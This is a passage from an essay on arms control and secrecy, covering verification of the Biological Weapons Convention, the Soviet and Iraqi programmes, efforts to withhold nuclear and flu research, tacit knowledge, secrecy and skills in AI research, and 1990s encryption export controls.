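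Specialists call the rule behind this wording the general purpose criterion. As CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) explains, a state may hold relevant materials only for a permitted purpose, and only in types and quantities that fit it. The rule covers even germs that nobody has discovered yet, but it makes cheating hard to prove. Vaccine makers and weapons plants both need dangerous organisms and tanks to grow them in, so an inspector who finds these still has to work out what they are for. Measuring stocks would not settle the matter either, because microbes multiply, and a government can keep a few samples in a freezer instead of a stockpile. A biological weapons plant also needs no rare raw material and no unusual amount of electricity.

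The lack of an inspectorate was also a political choice. Britain proposed a treaty in 1969 that would have banned research and included verification. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to slides by the historian Milton Leitenberg published by CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

A party that suspects another of a violation can ask it for an explanation, or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories. Only China joined it in voting for an inquiry. The lack of inspectors also harms innocent states, because nobody can clear them. Leitenberg lists false Soviet charges against the United States going back to 1949. Central Committee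 documents from 1953 describe how officials faked the best-known ones, about the Korean War.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, and it violated the treaty from the start. Its biological weapons programme dated from 1928 and had stagnated by the late 1960s. According to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016), most senior defence officials had come to think that nuclear weapons mattered far more, and the military command considered closing the programme. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, but in 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly ordered a large expansion of its own, based on the new techniques of genetic engineering.

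Zilinskas attributes much of the Soviet weapons programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with good connections in the Communist Party. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Ovchinnikov saw that he could bring modern biology into the country by offering it to the military. American agencies had also used double agents to suggest that the United States was keeping a secret programme after 1969, which may have accidentally encouraged the Soviet one. Leitenberg calls the operation "inconceivably stupid", although he found no mention of it in the Politburo papers available to him.

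Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Alibek (1999), its former first deputy director, said in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities, and that Biopreparat made up over half of the whole programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's standard history, gives a total of 65,000 people. These figures are rough because Russia still keeps the programme's documents secret, and historians depend on what former staff have chosen to tell them.

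Few of those staff knew the full purpose of their work. Leitenberg's slides for CISSM describe layers of cover. Institutes used post-office box numbers as addresses, and about 15 per cent of their work really was civilian. Employees with some clearance learned that their institute also did defensive military research, and only a small group with top clearance learned that the purpose was to make weapons. At one institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had top clearance. When the treaty took effect, Pravda reported it but did not print the treaty's articles setting out the ban.

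Outsiders got a strong hint in April 1979, when a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in the late 1980s one was still presenting that account in Geneva and the United States. The Carter and Reagan administrations made six or seven formal protests, and Moscow replied that the protests were harming the treaty. The Americans had no right to visit Sverdlovsk, so the dispute went on for more than a decade.

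Good evidence came only from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and left for the West in October 1989. He described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to FAS. The British and American governments protested privately in May 1990. Alibek delivered the official Soviet denial to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him that "none of what is written here is true". Mikhail Gorbachev received a three-page memorandum on the programme that month, and then assured Western leaders that his country had no such weapons. The two governments kept the matter quiet because they did not want to weaken him. The public first learned Pasechnik's name from a British newspaper in 1994, Zilinskas notes.

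Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to stop. Alibek defected that autumn. In September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain on reciprocal visits, which over the next two years confirmed what the American and British governments already believed. Their visitors never got into Russia's military laboratories. Russian negotiators first wanted agreement on definitions and procedures, then demanded access to American military laboratories overseas. The arrangement had collapsed by 1996. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russian officials went back to saying that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

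Leitenberg counts 18 years of successful cheating and concludes that a state can cheat for that long when nobody verifies a treaty. His evidence also suggests that inspections might have made some difference. By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing when to destroy its biological stockpiles and the machines that filled the weapons, because the talks on a chemical weapons treaty made foreign visits likely. The military won repeated extensions, and advanced research continued throughout. Soviet leaders seem to have thought they could explain a laboratory to visitors, and evidently worried most about equipment that had no innocent explanation.

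### Inspectors in Iraq

Iraq is the best test of what inspectors can achieve when they have very strong powers. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, with the right to go anywhere in the country. Iraq at first denied having any biological weapons, then admitted to some defensive research. Its main production plant, al-Hakam, had survived the bombing because the American-led coalition did not know what it was. When UNSCOM's inspectors first visited in September 1991, the staff said the plant made animal feed, and the inspectors could not show otherwise.

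Trade records eventually exposed the plant at al-Hakam. Foreign companies had sold Iraq about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraqi hospitals used only a tiny fraction of that, and the government could not account for about 17 tonnes. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of his weapons programmes, fled to Jordan the following month, and Iraq then admitted that it had also loaded the agents into bombs and missile warheads. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996. Leitenberg reports that in 1994 and 1995, while the inspectors were still at work, Russia was negotiating to sell Iraq a complete production plant to replace it.

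So inspectors needed four years, and powers that no arms control treaty grants, to get a defeated country under sanctions to confess to a biological weapons programme. Nobody could prove that the programme was over until an army occupied the country. Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 but could not prove it, and the question was still open when UNSCOM left in December 1998. The American and British governments treated the gaps in Iraq's account as signs of hidden weapons, and invaded in 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to look for the weapons, found no stocks and concluded in 2004 that Iraq had probably destroyed them soon after the 1991 war.

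### The protocol of 2001

In 1991, before the Soviet and Iraqi admissions, the treaty's parties asked a group of government experts whether verification was feasible. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures, from satellite images to inspectors stationed permanently at a site. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the treaty. The parties then set up a negotiating body, the Ad Hoc Group, which started work on a legally binding protocol in January 1995.

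By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their most relevant sites, including biodefence programmes and high-security laboratories. A new international organisation would visit some of these at random and ask about declarations that didn't make sense. It could also investigate a suspicious site or disease outbreak at a party's request.

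The United States rejected the text that July. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a country that wanted biological weapons. He also said the visits would put American biodefence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk, and that no redrafting could solve these problems. American officials also worried that other states would use the protocol to weaken export controls. Because the group worked by consensus, the American rejection ended the negotiations. The group's mandate has never formally lapsed, and diplomats still take care to say that new talks don't replace it.

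Supporters of the protocol replied that no inspection system catches every violation, but that requiring governments to file declarations and receive visitors would make cheating riskier. They pointed out that chemical companies already accepted international inspectors and could cover sensitive equipment during a visit. Some were particularly annoyed that the United States rejected the protocol as too weak after its own negotiators had spent years pressing for fewer and less intrusive visits.

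The experience in Iraq favours the American argument about detection. UNSCOM visited al-Hakam repeatedly without learning what it was for, so an occasional visit with advance notice would probably have found nothing. But UNSCOM caught Iraq by comparing its statements with other people's records, and the protocol would have produced regular official statements to compare in the same way. The existing system, in which parties have exchanged voluntary annual declarations since 1987, is much weaker. The Soviet Union falsely declared that its programme was purely defensive.

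### Another try since 2022

The parties did not return to verification until 2022, when a review conference created a working group on strengthening the treaty. The most ambitious proposal in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) was to set up a further group to develop verification measures, which could include mandatory declarations, on-site inspections and a dedicated organisation. This would not create inspectors, and the new group would report to the review conference due in 2032.

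By February 2026 the parties agreed that this further group should exist, but disagreed about what it should examine. The United States wanted it to look only at the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Several other delegations wanted verification to cover the whole treaty, including the promise to share biological technology for peaceful uses. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft in recent sessions. In August the United States questioned whether measures should be legally binding.

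At the end of that month, officials counted 93.5 per cent of the text as agreed, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Because the group works by consensus, any government can still block the rest. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process could collapse and return the parties to where they were in 2021. The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. In a video address, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged the delegates to agree within the week and said that AI and other new technologies were making biology's destructive power easier to access (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*).

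### The chemical treaty's inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of four people, who organise meetings and help governments with paperwork. The 2025 draft would increase the unit to seven. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation in The Hague with about 500 staff. Its inspectors watched governments destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, a job the governments completed in 2023. In a normal year the inspectors visit over 200 industrial sites. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere on another's territory, and the host may not refuse, although no party has ever done so.

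The chemical ban also depends on purpose, since many of the chemicals involved have ordinary uses. But armies need poison gas by the tonne, and the treaty's annexes list the chemicals that matter most, so a factory can declare what it makes and an inspector can check. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) argues instead that only the chemical treaty has monitoring because governments thought chemical weapons were more effective on the battlefield than biological ones, and so cared more about whether others were cheating. Timing probably mattered as well. The Soviet Union had resisted foreign inspectors on its soil for decades and accepted them in a missile treaty only in 1987, after the biological treaty was agreed but before the chemical one was.

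Inspectors have not stopped all cheating on the chemical weapons ban. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept part of its programme. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that Syrian forces later used sarin and chlorine. These findings gave other governments an authoritative account to act on, and the Biological Weapons Convention has no body that could produce one.

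### The Australia Group

The main practical barrier to buying the means to make biological weapons is the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries. Australia convened it in 1985, after UN investigators found that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran, and it now has 42 member countries plus the European Union. It added biological items in the early 1990s. Its lists cover human, animal and plant pathogens, toxins, and dual-use equipment such as large fermenters, as well as chemicals and the equipment to make them. Members require an export licence for anything on the lists, but they approve most applications, because most buyers are hospitals, universities and drug companies. If one member refuses a sale on weapons grounds, the others agree to consult it before approving a similar one. These commitments are legally binding only through each member's own law.

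Many developing countries have long objected to the group. The 1972 treaty promises them the "fullest possible exchange" of biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and they see the group as a club of rich countries that decides who gets access. The dispute resurfaced in August 2026, when some importing countries wanted a way to challenge refused licences and exporting countries insisted on their sovereign right to decide. India, once a critic, joined the group in 2018. China, which makes much of the same equipment, has not joined.

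There is no good estimate of how much the lists have delayed anyone. In the 1980s Iraq legally bought germ cultures from an American collection with the Commerce Department's approval, and the lists would have made those purchases harder. A government that buys abroad leaves evidence with its suppliers, as Khan's centrifuge customers did, and the lists add a licence application to that evidence, even if officials approve it. The lists do much less against a country with its own biotechnology industry, and would hardly have hindered the Soviet Union.

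Export lists also could not stop Soviet scientists from leaving when their country collapsed. Iran tried hard to recruit at two of the main institutes in 1997, but Leitenberg could identify only ten or twelve people who went to Iran, none of them from Biopreparat's four major institutes. GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000) records that the United States paid to keep former weapons scientists in peaceful work and dismantled a huge anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. More scientists may have left than were identified, but the feared exodus does not seem to have happened.

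### Did the ban restrain anyone?

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people expected in the 1970s. CBW Events credits the treaty with a major part in this. Trager argues in more detail that a ban matters even when a large state breaks it. He says that Syria is the only country that has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that a scientist could not admit to working on them. This makes it harder to recruit good people, and it means governments cannot gain prestige from the weapons the way India and Pakistan did from their nuclear tests. Trager concedes that nobody can be very certain what states would have built without the treaty.

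The other explanation is that most governments gave up something they did not want. Britain and the United States had both abandoned their biological weapons before the treaty existed, and the American government judged that such weapons were not militarily useful. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own side. A country with nuclear weapons has little need of biological ones for deterrence. Even the Soviet programme fits this view to some extent. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in a book of some 900 pages, could not say whom the weapons were for.

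The ban alone could do little to stop states that wanted biological weapons. The Soviet Union expanded its programme as it signed the treaty, South Africa ran a small one in the 1980s while a party to it, and Iraq, which had signed but not ratified, built its own. In recent years the US State Department has judged that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes. Both countries deny it, and no inspectorate exists to settle the matter.

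The treaty did make the Soviet weapons less useful, however. Zilinskas explains that Moscow classified the programme more strictly than its nuclear weapons because the programme was about to become illegal. Very few officers knew about the weapons, so very few could plan or train to use them. The Soviet Union had enormous production capacity but, as far as anyone has found, no clear plan for the weapons. Its government was determined enough to continue the programme despite the limits that secrecy imposed.

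The norm and the low demand probably reinforced each other, since it is easier to keep a promise not to build something of doubtful value. Trager warns against expecting the same of autonomous weapons, which armies think will be useful. An unverified ban on building frontier AI would be even harder to sustain, because governments and companies want it enough to be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

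## Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading

Secrecy made the Soviet Union's biological weapons harder for its own officers to use. Scientists and governments have also used secrecy to stop other countries from learning how to build a weapon. Secrecy is cheap and needs no treaty, but it works only if everyone who could publish cooperates, and nobody can take back a published fact.

### The fission papers

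Physicists tried secrecy before any government asked them to. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. If each split released more neutrons, they could split other nuclei in a chain reaction and perhaps cause an explosion. Leo Szilard, an unemployed Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reconstructs Szilard's campaign to keep the research secret.

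Only two groups were then measuring the neutrons, one at Columbia University in New York and one in Paris, though each assumed it had many competitors. When Szilard first raised secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading physicist at Columbia, Fermi answered "Nuts!" He thought a bomb unlikely and considered publication basic to scientific morality. But in March 1939 he let Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, outvote him, and asked the journal Physical Review to hold the Columbia papers.

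Szilard's friends then cabled Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. They proposed that authors keep sending papers to the journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but that the journals delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did Niels Bohr, who doubted that it would work. Joliot refused. His group had already published that fission releases neutrons, and a press report had led him to think the Americans were publishing too. He also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees.

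In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, and official research began in both countries.

The second attempt came in 1940, as Germany was overrunning France. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his seat on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the official American history of the bomb, describes his proposal for a committee to control publication in all American scientific journals. Breit's reviewers circulated sensitive papers to a few people who needed them, and he promised the authors that their work would eventually be published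 with its original date. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, without government help. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to release the secret research.

Weart thinks one withheld result may have mattered a great deal. Fermi had found that carbon would work in a reactor, and his university asked him not to publish. German scientists measured carbon later that year, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The historian Mark Walker has since argued that German army scientists knew that very pure carbon might work but thought it too expensive. If so, withholding Fermi's result mattered less than Weart supposed.

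The embargo was also a sign that American fission research had become secret. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

Breit had some unusual advantages. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and by June 1940 the physicists all feared the same enemy. A year earlier, one refusal had ended the scheme, because neither group would hold off publishing while the other took the credit.

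### Designing a bomb from public sources

The American government released Smyth's history of the Manhattan Project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how a group of physicists in Pennsylvania, none of them a specialist, used the history and the prewar literature to prepare seminars on reactors and atomic bombs.

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested how far a small country could get toward building a bomb using only unclassified sources. It asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the next year. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) describe the rules of this Nth Country Experiment. The team could use the laboratory's computers, but they communicated with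 the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer by looking surprised. The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three, ending in spring 1967. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the team's report, told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of roughly the same order as the one at Hiroshima.

The team never built anything. An appendix to their report estimated that the plants to make the fissile material would cost a country about $60 million at 1960s prices and need several hundred people to run them. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have produced the design, since these were in the top quarter of American PhDs. The three also knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory, had not known. The United States could no longer keep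 that fact secret after August 1945.

In 1979 the US government went to court to stop The Progressive, a magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had worked out the design and said all his sources were unclassified. But American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone produces it. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication.

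Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) makes a case for secrecy even when it only delays the spread of knowledge. Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country "move faster" by steering its scientists away from dead ends. He noted that Joliot's group had left a simple step out of their theory of the chain reaction, and that no physicist had noticed for about a year.

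The ban on Morland's article lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. By suing, the government had signalled to readers that the article was worth studying. The ban failed because other people could do what Morland had done. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the H-bomb secret. The Energy Department classified the letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. Charles Hansen, a private citizen, then explained the secret in a letter to another senator. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the government gave up the day after a Madison newspaper printed a classified letter in full.

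Five countries had the hydrogen bomb when Warren ruled. Since then, only India (in 1998) and North Korea (in 2016 and 2017) have announced testing one, so the industrial obstacles he described probably mattered more than access to the concept. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and the limits of such censorship were still unsettled when the government tried to restrict published encryption code in the 1990s.

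### The bird flu papers

Biologists faced a similar dispute in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. The natural virus seldom infected humans but had killed over half of those known to have caught it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, asked the journals Science and Nature to leave out details that could help someone misuse the work, but it could not force them to. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*).

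In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority concluded in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) that the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, and that health officials could use the results to monitor wild strains. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data would be directly useful to someone planning harm.

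Both sides wanted to share sensitive results only with people who needed them, but they had no way to do it. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that they "couldn't make redaction work", because there was no international mechanism for passing on the details and no agency would take on the job. Breit had shared results this way by mailing manuscripts to colleagues in one country, but the health officials who needed the flu data were spread across the world.

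The Dutch government used an export control instead, and made Fouchier get a licence before he sent his final paper to Science. From 2012, American officials reviewed the riskiest experiments before funding them, and in October 2014 they stopped funding some kinds altogether while they wrote new rules. Stopping an experiment before it begins leaves no results to suppress, but Epstein points out that the policies cover only government-funded research.

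### What written instructions leave out

The people who argued over these papers mostly assumed that a capable reader could act on them, but sociologists who study laboratories are less sure. They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and so "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means", in a definition quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*.

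*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that designing nuclear weapons depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that the world could partly lose the ability. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, a later generation would have the physics textbooks but would have to relearn much else by trial and error. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, gives the Soviet case as evidence. In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists set out to copy it and still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain also took longer than the Americans, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

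This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Soviet Union also had to build an entire industry to make plutonium in a country ruined by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and accept that someone willing to take shortcuts might assemble a crude device fairly quickly.

Livermore, the laboratory that later ran the Nth Country Experiment, is a better example. When it opened in 1952, its designers had all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, but their first two test devices failed. One was too weak to knock down the tower it stood on. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), blames inexperience, though he adds that the newcomers were also trying novel designs. He reports that the American laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer, and that they had only about 50 fully experienced designers at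 the height of the Cold War.

Some of this knowledge has been lost. In the 2000s American engineers tried to remake a warhead material, code-named Fogbank, which their predecessors had stopped producing around 1989. Few of the original staff were left and the records were incomplete, so the engineers had to work out parts of the process again, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. They succeeded, which fits Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme but doesn't stop it.

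Dennis also describes how this kind of barrier weakens over time. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor at Berkeley. Today a factory can buy an accelerator. PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for technicians with "golden hands", but manufacturers built that skill into machines that now do the job routinely.

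Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, has made the fullest case that the need for skill limits the development of biological weapons. Her book, reviewed in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), draws on interviews with veterans of the Soviet and American programmes. She argues that management matters as much as science, because people pass on tacit knowledge only if they work closely together and can admit mistakes. In the Soviet Union, rigid planning and secrecy led staff to follow "correct" procedures and sometimes to fake results. The American programme suffered from poor coordination and repeated reorganisation. According to *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), hidden programmes have the most trouble because secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads among staff. The Soviet Union still made anthrax by the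 hundred tonnes, so a rich state that keeps trying can overcome these problems.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, had much less time. Some estimates put its wealth near $1 billion, and its members included people with science degrees, among them a biologist trained at Kyoto University. Between 1990 and 1995 it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, but these attempts killed nobody. Scientists later found that the anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 matched a strain used to vaccinate animals.

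The group did better with chemicals. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011) and concluded that the leaders gave the biological work to a few trusted followers who lacked practical experience. Aum's biological failures were therefore partly due to bad management, and a better-run group might have got further with the same money. The failures are still evidence against the idea that published science and a budget are enough.

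### Secrets and staff in AI research

AI research was unusually open until recently. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and OpenAI described its GPT-3 model in some detail in 2020. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, citing competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay papers on generative AI by six months if it considered them strategic. But Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of their methods, so a newcomer can learn a lot even if American companies publish nothing.

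Reasoning models give a rough measure of how long secrets last in this field. These models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers train them largely by rewarding correct answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. The company published charts showing that the model improved with more of this training and with more time to work on each answer, but it kept the method secret and hid the model's full reasoning from users.

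DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the finished model, R1, with its weights and a paper explaining the training. Moonshot AI described a similar method the same day. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the basic effect in a very small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30.

OpenAI's method stayed secret for about four months, and once DeepSeek had published a version of it, others needed only days to repeat the effect on a small scale. OpenAI had revealed the most useful fact, that the approach worked, by releasing a product. DeepSeek was also unusually well prepared, having published one of R1's main training techniques in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which would have saved DeepSeek some work.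 A less experienced developer would probably have taken longer.

AI methods are easier to reproduce from a description than bombs or germs, because the work is done in software and a rival can test an idea in hours. But practical skill matters more in very large training runs. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Few companies have enough chips for their engineers to practise keeping such a run going.

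For that reason, developers compete hard for experienced people. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Former OpenAI staff, including leaders of the GPT-3 work, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million each, and hired several who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Meta was paying for knowledge it could not get from published papers, as were the laboratories that hired Berkeley's cyclotron builders.

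The law can punish people who take documents. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres to benefit China. But blocking the movement of people would not have stopped DeepSeek. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China.

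### Can AI models supply the missing skill?

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued in early 2024 that AI would not remove the barrier to biological weapons, because new tools require new expertise (summarised in George Mason University, 2024). Tests since then have given mixed results.

*Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, chosen because their answers are hard to find in print. Expert virologists averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published the same year, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that specialists had overrated tacit knowledge, since models could put much of it into words.

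*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether such advice helps people do laboratory work. In the study, 153 people with little experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. This is the most direct evidence so far that hands-on skill still matters, but the study tested models from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have come out since.

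AI engineering involves no lab work, so models face fewer obstacles there. *PaperBench*, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 20 research papers without the original code. The best agent scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, researchers who had or were pursuing doctorates scored 41 per cent after 48 hours, compared with 27 per cent for OpenAI's o1. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model had beaten every human applicant on the company's two-hour exam for engineers who make AI software run faster. In January 2026 the company said it had repeatedly had to redesign the exam to stay ahead of its models.

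Anthropic cautioned that the exam does not measure the instincts engineers develop over years, which are a large part of what Meta was paying for. But if models acquire those instincts too, a developer that is behind could get some of that experience by renting or downloading a model instead of hiring engineers. It would still need enough chips to run the experiments.

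## Encryption: United States export controls in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Anyone who copies an encryption program onto an ordinary computer can use it at once, whereas a reader of the fission papers or the H-bomb article still had to build something. For a long time the main users of encryption were armies and diplomats, and the US State Department kept it on the Munitions List, which consists mostly of weapons. In the 1990s banks, shops and private citizens wanted it for the internet, but the government spent most of the decade trying to keep strong encryption out of exported products.

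The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised the State Department on licences. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2005) explains that an exporter of munitions needed individual approval and had to name the final customer. Approval could take weeks or months, and a software company selling through dealers often didn't know its final customers. For dual-use goods, officials considered whether a foreign firm could supply the same product, but they did not have to do so for munitions.

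The government first tried to control encryption research. In the 1970s academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key. The government wanted powers over this research similar to those it claimed over nuclear weapons information, but a committee that studied the problem proposed only that authors voluntarily show their papers to the NSA. The government then turned to products, and in 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, to quickly approve exports of products with keys of up to 40 bits.

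### What key length means

A bit is a 0 or a 1, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If the encryption method has no other weakness, an eavesdropper has to try the keys one after another. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group known as the EFF, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested 88 billion keys a second. At that speed, the time needed to try every key would be:

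| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^20 years |

On average, a search succeeds halfway through. The last figure is billions of times the age of the universe.

The first public break of a 40-bit key on the web came in August 1995. A programmer had posted a recording of a session protected by the export version of Netscape, then the leading web browser, and challenged others to read it. Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, found the key in eight days using 112 workstations, two hours after a team in Britain, Australia and Sweden had found it. Netscape replied that the computing time was worth about $10,000, but a few months later a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) broke a key for $584. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg,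 a graduate student at Berkeley, broke one in three and a half hours using about 250 idle machines. *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (Goldberg, 1997) reports that the decrypted message was "This is why you should use a longer key".

The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government had adopted in 1977 and banks still used, lasted slightly longer. Volunteers first broke a DES message in 1997, after 96 days. The EFF's machine took 56 hours in July 1998. Six months later the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers, took 22 hours and 15 minutes, as EFF (1999) announced.

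Even so, 40-bit encryption could hinder the NSA. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second. If everyone used even weak encryption, the equipment could not sort the traffic. The agency could spend hours on one suspicious message, but not on each of millions of ordinary ones.

### PGP, printed code and the courts

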